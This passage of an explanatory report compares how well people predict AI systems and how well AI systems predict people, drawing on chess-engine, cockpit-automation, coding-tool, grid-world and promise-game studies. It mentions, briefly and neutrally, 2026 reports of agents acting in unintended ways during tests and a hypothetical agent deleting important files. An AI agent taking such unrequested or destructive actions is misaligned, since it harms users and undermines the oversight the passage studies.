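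The engines also did worse with partners they weren't designed for. With Maia 1900 as the weak member of each team, the expector designed for Maia 1100 scored only 53% in the tag-team format, and the tree engine scored 41.5%. When the weak member was a version of Stockfish limited to about Maia 1100's strength, the expector scored 44%. Maia 1100 and the limited Stockfish play about equally well but make different mistakes, so an engine designed around the mistakes of one is poorly prepared for those of the other.

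This matters for human partners, who also differ from one another. Hamade and colleagues tested the expector with 23 programs that each imitated a particular Lichess player, giving it only a general Maia model of players at a similar level. Its median score was 53.3%, and it clearly beat Leela's team when paired with 18 of the 23. No people played in these experiments, and a human partner might learn over time how the engine tends to play, which Maia cannot do.

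Hamade and colleagues call a strong engine's moves interpretable if a weaker player can find an effective way to continue. Moves can meet this standard without being predictable. Maia had to find a good move in the position its partner left, but didn't have to predict the partner's move. A person could likewise be surprised by an engine's move and still know what to do next.

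## Anticipating what an autonomous system will do next

Someone who supervises an autonomous system may have less chance to respond to a surprise than a chess player partnered with an engine, because the system can take many steps before the supervisor notices anything unusual. Airline pilots have faced this problem since at least the 1980s, when computers took over much of the work of flying.

### What pilots expected of cockpit automation

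In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) studied pilots of the Boeing 737-300, whose flight management system can control the aircraft for most of a flight. The system has different modes for controlling the aircraft, such as "climb at this rate" or "follow the planned descent". Pilots choose modes and enter targets for altitude or speed, but the system also changes modes by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or is about to leave its safe speed range.

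The researchers first sent a survey to 887 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. About two-thirds of those who replied said that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% said it had modes or features they didn't understand. They described 28 incidents involving mode changes that nobody had commanded. Pilots with a surprise to describe may have been more likely to reply.

Other surprises came from instructions that the pilots had forgotten. One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000, and they did not update the altitude in the computer. At the point where it should have started to descend, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 to 190 knots. After the pilots started the descent themselves, the system made the aircraft descend at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the planned path. This triggered an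 air traffic control alert, and the aircraft reached its maximum speed.

To test pilots' expectations directly, Sarter and Woods had 20 of them fly a simulated one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had experience with computerized cockpits, averaging about 1,000 hours, and six were finishing their training. An instructor acted as copilot and air traffic controller. During quiet periods, the pilots answered questions about what the system would do or how they would respond to it.

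| Question | Pilots who answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Which two main messages about engine control will appear during takeoff? | 5 of 20 |
| At what altitude does the mode for abandoning a landing become available? | 5 of 20 |
| What will the system do if the aircraft climbs too steeply? | 9 of 20 |
| How would you abort a takeoff at 40 knots? | 4 of 20 |
| What are the three ways to leave the approach mode once the aircraft is following the landing signals? | 3 of 20 |

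The first three questions resemble a forward simulation test. The other two ask what the pilot would do, but answering correctly can also require predicting the system. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the engines toward takeoff power, and if a pilot pulls the levers back, it moves them forward again. To abort at 40 knots, the pilot therefore has to switch off the automatic throttle. Sixteen pilots left out this step. When the researchers asked them about it, three realized they had forgotten it.

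The first two results probably underestimate the pilots' understanding, because some may have known how the aircraft would behave without remembering the abbreviations on the display or the exact altitude. But the pilots also made wrong predictions in flight. Eight switched on the approach mode without first selecting a lower altitude and were surprised when the aircraft did not descend.

The 14 experienced pilots did much better than the six trainees on only three tasks. In one of these, nine of the experienced pilots but none of the trainees knew that the system would change modes if the climb was too steep.

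Fewer than six pilots had trouble with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. The researchers had deliberately included situations that pilots had found difficult in their earlier work, so the counts in the table don't show how often pilots are surprised on an ordinary flight. In later studies of the more advanced Airbus A320, they still found mode errors and surprises.

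### Why pilots missed mode changes

The 1990 crash of an A320 short of the runway at Bangalore shows how a mode can change unnoticed. The aircraft entered a mode called "open descent", in which the engines idle and the aircraft descends to maintain its speed. Pilots could start this mode by selecting a lower altitude and then pulling a knob. But when the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target altitude, selecting a lower altitude was enough.

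Sarter and Woods think the pilot didn't know the aircraft was so close to the target and therefore had no reason to expect a mode change or check the display for one. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines idling.

The pilot needed to know both the rule and the aircraft's current state to predict the effect of selecting a lower altitude. Cockpit displays showed the active mode and any armed mode (one set to engage later), but did little to help pilots foresee changes the system would make by itself. Other information was spread over several screens. In the simulator, the researchers switched off the signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway, which made two indicators disappear. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the display.

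Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, conclude that surprises are most likely when three conditions occur together:

- the system acts without an immediately preceding command
- the user's mental model has gaps
- the system gives little information about what it is doing and will do next

Researchers found that crews usually discovered a misunderstanding from the aircraft's movements rather than from the displays, which can leave little time to correct it. Mode changes are most frequent during climb and descent, when pilots are busiest and have the least time to work out what the system will do.

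Gaps in pilots' knowledge can last for years because pilots can do most of their work with a few familiar modes. After the simulated flight, one pilot said, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods suspect that many pilots are overconfident about how well they understand the system. Their evidence is indirect because they compared survey answers with simulator performance, rather than each pilot's confidence with that pilot's accuracy.

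Most surprises had no serious consequences. Training managers told the researchers that pilots most needed to learn when to switch the automation off. A pilot who does this in time doesn't need to know what the system would have done next, just as Marvin's workers could avoid a loss by pressing "compute".

### From cockpit modes to language-model agents

Language-model agents are designed to act without a command for every step. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model combined with a "harness", a program that calls the model and runs tools for it. The harness repeats a cycle of reasoning, acting and observing without needing human guidance. After a single instruction to fix a bug, an agent might search the code, edit a file, run a test and use the result to choose its next step.

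As in the cockpit, the agent's next step depends on a state the user may not be tracking. A test result or a sentence on a web page can change what the agent does, even if the user never sees it. A log of completed steps helps her understand what has happened, but she still has to infer what comes next.

An agent can be harder to predict than a flight management system. The Boeing's modes follow fixed rules, so the researchers could write down the correct answers before the simulated flight. An agent can combine its tools in many ways, and it may behave differently when given the same task again.

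An agent's variation between runs limits how well anyone can predict it. Suppose an agent takes its usual option 80% of the time at each of three points in a task. Even someone who knows these probabilities can foresee all three choices only 51% of the time (0.8³). To measure how well people understand such an agent, researchers should ask them for probabilities and compare these with the agent's choices over many runs. After a single run, a good forecast may look bad because the agent happened to take an unusual option.

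In 2026, AI developers reported that agents had acted in unintended ways during tests. These reports show that agents sometimes surprise people, but how accurately people predict agents also depends on how often agents act as expected.

### The chance of foreseeing a whole sequence

Small errors in predicting single steps add up over a long task. If a person predicts each step correctly with probability p, and success on one step doesn't affect the next, the chance of predicting all n steps is

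P(all steps correct) = pⁿ

With 95% accuracy per step, the chance of foreseeing a 20-step sequence is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% |

To have a 90% chance of foreseeing all 20 steps, a person would need to predict each one with about 99.5% accuracy.

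Real steps are not independent, and this can change the result. If a user predicts each of 20 steps correctly 95% of the time, her chance of getting all 20 right in a run could be anything from zero to 95%. It would be zero if she got exactly one step wrong in every run, with the error equally likely at any step, and 95% if she got every step right in 95% of the runs and every step wrong in the others.

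Surprises probably cluster in certain tasks, as they did for the pilots, who had little trouble with routine operations and much more with unusual ones. Suppose three-quarters of an agent's tasks are routine, and the user predicts 99% of the steps in routine tasks but only 83% in unusual ones. Her average accuracy is still 95%, but she foresees the whole sequence in about 62% of tasks, including 82% of the routine ones and only about 2% of the unusual ones. Her average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well she predicts the tasks where she most needs to pay attention.

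One wrong prediction can lead to others. If a user expects a coding agent to repair a function and the agent instead replaces it with a software library, most of her expectations about later steps will also be wrong. She can revise them after the first surprise if she is watching the agent work, but if she leaves and comes back an hour later, she may find a result she never considered.

Often she doesn't need to foresee every step. Like the passenger in Yudkowsky's airport example, she may care only about the result, such as whether the agent fixes the bug. If she divides the 20 steps into four stages and predicts each stage with 95% accuracy, her chance of being right about all four is 81%.

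A user may need to foresee a rare but harmful action. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of deleting an important file at each step, whatever it has done before. A user who always predicts that it won't will be right 99% of the time. But the agent will delete at least one important file in 18% of 20-step tasks and 87% of 200-step tasks. For long tasks, asking the user how likely the agent is to delete an important file at some point during the task is therefore more useful than scoring her predictions of single steps.

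### Showing the next steps in advance

Sarter and Woods suggest displays that show a system's past and predicted behavior. A pilot could then see in advance that the aircraft was not going to start its descent. They point out that such a display would be hard to build because the system's behavior also depends on future events.

An agent can also make its behavior easier to predict by showing its user a plan before it starts. Suppose the plan lets her predict 12 of the 20 steps with certainty, while the other eight depend on what the agent finds. If she predicts each of those eight independently with 95% accuracy, she has a 66% chance of foreseeing the whole sequence, compared with 36% if she had to predict all 20 steps that way. This assumes that the agent follows the plan. If it changes the plan after a failed test, she needs to see the new version, or she may keep expecting steps the agent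 has abandoned.

A plan could also make her more confident without making her predictions much better. GPT-4's explanations had this effect in Hong and Roth's experiment, and the diagram in *Neural Transparency* raised trust in a chatbot without making people feel more able to predict unintended behavior. Researchers could test whether a plan helps by showing it to half of the users and asking everyone how likely the agent is to complete the task, change files outside a given folder, or ask for help. They could then compare the two groups' Brier scores.

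Developers could also require the user's approval before each action. The user then wouldn't have to foresee an action long in advance, but she would still have to judge its consequences. Sarter and Woods considered a similar rule for cockpits, under which every team member, human or machine, would have to agree to an input before it took effect. They thought checking every input would be counterproductive because automation is supposed to reduce work. In the 20-step example with 95% accuracy, a user would review 20 requests to find one surprise on average. Asking for approval only before actions that are hard to undo could reduce this burden, if developers can identify those actions reliably.

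### Forecasting the benefit of AI tools

Before people give a task to an AI tool, they also have to judge whether the tool will save them time. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, tested such forecasts in a randomized trial (Becker, Rush et al., 2025). Sixteen experienced software developers completed 246 tasks in established projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mainly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

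Experienced developers in a field study predicted that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24%, but it increased the time by 19%, according to InfoQ's *AI Coding Tools Underperform in Field Study with Experienced Developers* (2025). After the trial, they still believed that AI had reduced the time by 20%, according to the study's abstract, quoted in *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, these percentages correspond to the following times:

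| Estimate or result | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 119 minutes |

Experience with the tasks hardly changed the developers' estimate. This is likely in part because they did each task only once, either with or without AI, so they couldn't see how long it would have taken the other way. Marvin's workers, by contrast, saw after every choice whether they had gained or lost money.

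The trial measured how well developers predicted the benefit of AI tools, not how well they predicted the tools' behavior. Suppose a change takes 40 minutes by hand. A developer correctly predicts that the tool will produce a working version in ten minutes, but she then spends 35 minutes checking it, so the change takes five minutes longer than it would have by hand. Another developer might save time with a tool whose edits constantly surprise her, as long as she can check them quickly.

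A forecast of time saved also depends on how well people know their own working speed, including how long they take to write instructions and correct mistakes. The developers may have misjudged any of these, so the gap between the 24% reduction in time they forecast and the 19% increase that occurred doesn't show how wrong their mental models of the tools were. The study covered a small group working on familiar code with tools from early 2025, so the slowdown may not apply to newer tools or less experienced developers.

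## Whether AI systems predict people better than people predict AI systems

Companies also use software to predict people. For example, before offering a customer a discount, a sales agent built on a language model may have to estimate whether she will keep her promise to buy. If it predicts her better than she predicts it, the company has an advantage in the negotiation.

Whether AI systems predict people better than people predict AI systems is a separate question from whether AI systems predict people better than other people do. A language model could predict customers' behavior better than human forecasters do, even if the customers predict the model's behavior just as well as it predicts theirs.

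### What a fair comparison needs

In a fair comparison, both sides do the same task with the same information. A model that has read a customer's last hundred messages has an advantage over a customer who has never used the model.

Raw accuracy can still mislead, because some behavior is easy to guess and some is partly random. A corrected score allows for both:

corrected score = (accuracy − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

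The baseline is the accuracy of guessing or of a simple strategy. The ceiling is the best accuracy anyone could reach, given how random the behavior is. Suppose a predictor is right 55% of the time, the baseline is 25%, and the ceiling is 85%. The corrected score is (55 − 25)/(85 − 25), or 0.5. With a baseline of 50% and a ceiling of 95%, the same 55% accuracy would score only 0.11.

The score depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Workers who predicted Vicki's exact answers about images were right 51% of the time after feedback, while always guessing Vicki's usual answer to the question was right 31% of the time. With that as the baseline, the workers score 0.29, assuming a ceiling of 100%, which holds if Vicki always gives the same answer to the same question about the same image. If the baseline were random guessing among Vicki's 1,000 possible answers, they would score 0.51.

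Researchers can estimate the limit on how accurately anyone can predict an AI agent by running it repeatedly from the same starting point. Suppose the agent always has two options and picks its usual one with probability m. Nobody can predict its choices with accuracy above m, and two runs agree with probability m² + (1 − m)². If they agree 68% of the time, m is 80%. The limit is harder to estimate for people, because someone who faces the same choice twice may remember her first answer or change her mind.

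### People and a program predicting the same players

In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) had people and software predict the same behavior on a grid with walls and colored blocks. A player can stay put, move in four directions, or pick up and drop blocks. The researchers scripted ten agents with rules such as "walk clockwise around the edge" or "carry a green block to a corner". They also had ten people act out the same ten behaviors without seeing the code.

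In one experiment, 25 people watched 20 steps by a human player and predicted the next five. Another experiment used the same procedure with the scripted agents. The researchers compared these predictions with those of their program, ROTE, which has a language model write up to 30 short computer programs that could explain what a player has done so far. ROTE weights each program by how well it fits:

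P(program | moves so far) ∝ P(program) × P(moves so far | program)

ROTE allows for some random moves. Suppose it gives a 90% chance to the move a program predicts and 2% to each of the other five. If two programs start out equally likely, and the first correctly predicts 19 of the 20 moves while the second predicts 18, the first becomes 45 times as likely as the second (0.9/0.02). ROTE then runs the programs and picks the move with the highest total probability.

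The table gives the accuracy of ROTE's best version and of the best language model that the researchers asked directly for the next move. They published people's scores only in a bar chart, so the last column describes how people compared with ROTE.

| Target | ROTE | Language model, asked directly | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents, up to ten steps ahead | 52% | 34% | No significant difference from ROTE (p = 0.17) |
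| Human players, up to ten steps ahead | 33% | 18% | About as accurate as ROTE |
| Language-model agents in a simulated home, next action | 54% | 33% | Not tested |

A random guess among six moves is right 17% of the time, so the language model did little better than chance on human players.

ROTE's accuracy may have been lower on human players because they were harder for any method to predict. If the scripts leave nothing to chance, the best possible predictor would be right about scripted agents 100% of the time, and ROTE's corrected score is 0.43. Its score for human players would be the same if the best possible predictor were right about them about 55% of the time. Nobody knows the true limit for these players, who may have wandered, changed their minds or misunderstood the rule.

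People also had more information than ROTE, because they first saw three other examples of the player's behavior, and they predicted only five steps while ROTE predicted ten. Jha and colleagues consider the comparison fair because language models have seen many grid worlds and agent programs in training. The lack of a significant difference is also only weak evidence that people and ROTE predicted equally well. The standard error of ROTE's 52% was about 5 percentage points, so the study could have missed a moderate gap.

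ROTE predicted human players better than people did when the players followed repetitive routines, such as moving up and down. People were better at predicting a clockwise patrol and players with a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

Scripted agents are a poor substitute for learned ones. Their behavior, like Marvin's errors, follows short rules that an observer may well think of, while a trained system's behavior may not follow such rules. The scripts also stay the same, whereas a developer can replace a language model.

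The language-model agents in the last row of the table did household chores in a simulator, and ROTE predicted which of 19 tools they would use next. Jha and colleagues found that forcing ROTE's programs into a strict set of states and transitions made these predictions significantly worse, though it had done no harm with scripted agents. The published scores for a second language model suggest the opposite but are less certain. No people predicted these agents' actions, so the study can't show whether people predict a language model's actions as well as software predicts people's.

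### Centaur and the reworded moral scenarios

In 2025, Binz and colleagues presented Centaur, a language model built to predict how people behave in psychology experiments. They made it by further training Llama-3.1 70B, an openly available model, on about 10 million responses from 160 experiments. They claimed that Centaur could predict human behavior in any experiment that can be described in words.

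In a 2023 study by Dillion and colleagues, GPT-3.5 rated 464 moral scenarios, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with people's. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues tested whether such agreement holds when the wording changes. They changed a few words, or even a single letter, in 30 of these scenarios, so that the meaning changed but most of the text stayed the same. For example, "cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him" became "cut the beard off of a local elder to shave him".

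The researchers had 374 Americans rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). People's average rating of the beard scenario rose from −2.9 to 0.5, while GPT-4o-mini's barely changed, from −3.9 to −3.8. People also approved of a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners (2.6) but not rightfully convicted ones (−1.4), whereas GPT-4o-mini gave both campaigns about 3.8.

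| Source of the ratings | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, new wording | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

People changed their ratings by 2.20 points on average. Centaur came closest to this but matched people's new ratings no better than Llama, the model it was based on.

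A correlation of 0.99 was easy to reach on the original scenarios because they were all clearly good or clearly bad, with average human ratings above 2 or below −1.9. The published averages imply that giving all the good acts one score and all the bad acts another would have been enough. For the reworded scenarios, repeating people's ratings of the originals would give a correlation of 0.54. Centaur's 0.61 is only slightly higher, and with 30 scenarios the difference could easily be due to chance.

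Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models generalize to similar text rather than similar meaning, and that researchers should check them against human answers in every new application. Their evidence comes from one kind of judgment, in scenarios designed to expose this weakness. Some of the reworded scenarios were bizarre, such as one about closing an elevator door before "an elderly mosquito" could get in. All four models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may detect such changes in meaning more often.

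Even a model that predicted these averages perfectly could be poor at predicting individuals. Ratings of the shaved elder had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so guessing the exact average would still often miss a single person's rating by two points or more. By contrast, in most tests of how well people predict AI, people have to predict single outputs. Comparing Centaur's correlations with people's accuracy in those tests would therefore favor Centaur.

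### Two versions of the same prediction

A predictor with a general understanding of how beliefs and wishes lead to actions should be able to apply it in different situations. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, using two tasks with the same logical structure.

In the first task, a character called Jason stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. The researchers told GPT-4o which fruit Jason liked and what he believed was in each container, and had it predict which one he would open. In the second, a character at a film festival chooses between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90. The nearer container corresponds to the earlier film, and each kind of fruit to a kind of film. The researchers tried all 243 combinations of beliefs, likes and actual contents.

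In both tasks, GPT-4o's predictions agreed best with a set of rules that takes account of beliefs, likes and effort, as a person would. These rules predict the nearby box in 85% of cases, so GPT-4o could have agreed with them often by always predicting the box. But its predictions agreed less with a rule that always predicts the box, so it was doing more than picking the nearest container.

GPT-4o's predictions in one task were a poor guide to its predictions in the other, with a correlation of only 0.48. When it inferred what a character liked from what he did, the correlation was 0.18. Its predictions and inferences also disagreed within each task. For example, GPT-4o might infer from an action that a character liked apples, but predict a different action for a character who liked apples.

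Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o can seem good at social reasoning without a consistent idea of how minds work. But part of the difference between the tasks may be reasonable, since waiting 85 more minutes for a film isn't obviously equivalent to walking 50 steps. The study also tests only one model, from May 2024, and compares it with rules instead of real people's choices. A predictor can be inconsistent between situations and still be accurate in the ones that matter to its user.

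### Promises and different partners

In *Words or Deeds?*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested predictions of choices that people made while dealing with AI. The data came from 42 students at a Chinese university, who each played six rounds with each of five agents. All five agents were GPT-4o, each instructed to show a different personality trait, such as agreeableness or extraversion.

In each round, the student and the agent could talk before choosing whether to cooperate. If both cooperated, they earned 2 points each. If only one cooperated, that player earned nothing and the other earned 3 points. If neither cooperated, both earned nothing. A student could therefore gain by promising to cooperate and breaking the promise.

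Eight openly available language models later predicted the students' choices. Given the record of earlier decisions, they distinguished cooperation from defection fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.80. Adding everything the players had said did not improve their predictions (0.79).

The conversations changed which choices the models got wrong. The table covers the 646 rounds in which students had said what they would do.

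| Rounds | Accuracy with earlier decisions in the game | Accuracy with the round's conversation added |
|---|---|---|
| Student kept her word (470) | 76% | 95% |
| Student broke her word (176) | 65% | 17% |
| All | 73% | 74% |

Someone who believed every statement would also have been right 73% of the time (470/646). The overall figure therefore does not show that the models had become much worse at predicting broken promises, which are the ones that would cost a sales agent money.

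The models' predictions also varied little with the agent a student was facing. In the games used to test the predictions, students cooperated with the agreeable agent in 70.6% of rounds and with the extraverted one in 54.5%. The models predicted 64.5% and 63.1% on average. Averaged over all five agents, the predictions were almost exactly right, so a developer who checked only this average would have missed the errors for individual agents.

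Giving the models a record of each student's past behavior reduced one of these errors. In 53 rounds, students announced a choice they had not yet made in that game. After reading the conversation, the models gave them a 69% chance of keeping their word, but the students did so only 40% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues added a list of what each student had said and then done in earlier rounds, the prediction fell to 40%. Adding students' personality scores did little to help the models predict how students responded to different agents.

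Zhang and colleagues did not ask people to predict the students' choices, and people might have made similar mistakes. The paper cites a 2017 study in which human observers overestimated how often others would keep promises and could not reliably tell which ones they would break. Zhang and colleagues also used fairly small models with reasoning switched off, so stronger models might do better.

Zhang and colleagues report that Gonzalez-Fernandez, Lu and Normann (2026) asked GPT-5 and people to predict players' choices in three games from what the players had said beforehand. GPT-5 was more accurate on average, although it was much worse at predicting defection than cooperation. This is evidence that AI can predict people better than other people can, but the study did not have people predict GPT-5's behavior.

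### How predictable AI is to someone with better access

In most experiments on how well people predict AI, participants see only the system's inputs and outputs, but developers can see more. A small neural network with access to all of Vicki's confidence values predicted Vicki's failures slightly better than workers who had received feedback. Smolin and Wilder could predict many of a capable language model's decisions from its other answers about the same case. Software made the predictions in both studies, so the results show how much information the systems contained rather than how well a person could use it.

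A developer can also run a copy of the system in the same situation. Suppose an agent chooses between two options and picks its usual one 80% of the time. A user who guesses its choice correctly 65% of the time has a corrected score of 0.5. A developer who runs the agent 30 times from the same point will almost certainly learn which option it usually picks. If she always predicts that option, she reaches the ceiling of 80% and a score of 1. The agent is equally random for both of them, so her score is higher because she knows much more about it.

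Copies have limits too. The developer must know what the agent will encounter, including any web pages it reads and the user's replies. Thirty runs are also too few to rule out rare actions. If an agent has a 1% chance of deleting an important file in each run, there is only a 26% chance that it will do so at least once in 30 runs.

Asking the system about itself is not a reliable substitute, as GPT-4.1's overconfidence shows.

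### The case for an asymmetry and the case against

One reason to expect AI systems to predict people better than people predict them is that language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, while people have no comparable experience of AI. People often start by expecting AI systems to behave as other people would. For example, they infer from one answer how a model will do on the next question, or expect a language-model opponent to reason further than it does.

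It is unclear how much training on human text helps AI systems predict people. Models match people's average ratings closely when the scenarios are clearly good or bad, but much less closely after small changes in the scenarios' meaning. In the grid world, when Jha and colleagues asked language models directly to predict human players, the models did hardly better than chance. Those models were small, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest current ones.

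AI developers can also learn from far more examples of behavior than a user, who sees only her own conversations. Centaur trained on millions of responses, and Maia needed millions of games to predict about half of people's chess moves. But people may need fewer examples. In the grid world, they predicted about as well as ROTE after seeing four examples of a player's behavior.

Data about many people doesn't necessarily show what one person will do. A company might know that 28% of customers who promise to buy don't, but not know which ones. If it refuses all of them a discount, it loses the customers who would have kept their promise. To tell them apart, it needs information about each customer, such as a record of whether they kept past promises.

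Frequent model changes also put people at a disadvantage, because they have to relearn where each new version fails. People's habits probably change more slowly than leading AI models do, so what a company learns about its customers may stay useful for longer. However, the results with different GPT-4o agents suggest that changing an agent can also change how people treat it, so a company that replaces its sales agent may have to update its predictions about customers too.

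The main argument against AI systems having an advantage is that researchers can rerun, inspect and test them as often as they like. Researchers can change one word in a question and ask it again, and the first attempt won't affect the second unless the model has access to the earlier conversation. They can't return a customer to the moment before she made a promise and observe her choice repeatedly. They can also examine a model's activations.

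These methods have been shown to reveal some of a system's behavior, but ordinary users rarely have the time or access to use them. A company that runs an AI agent may have its customers' records and the ability to test the agent, while each customer has neither. The larger gap in predictive ability may therefore be between companies and their customers, rather than between AI systems and people. This is an inference from what companies and customers have access to, and the experiments did not measure it.

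Neither Jha and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues had people predict a language model while a language model predicted them. The promise game could be used to test this. Before each choice, the student could state the probability that the agent would cooperate, and a separate model with the same information could state the probability that the student would cooperate.

Researchers would then need to correct the scores, because the agents cooperated in 77.7% of all rounds and the students in 64.5%. Suppose students predicted the agents with 80% accuracy and the model predicted the students with 75% accuracy. If the ceilings were 95% for agents and 90% for students, the students' corrected score would be 0.13 and the model's 0.41, so the model would be the better predictor despite its lower raw accuracy. Researchers could estimate the agents' ceiling by rerunning the agents, but they would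 have to show how the result changes under different assumptions about the students' ceiling.
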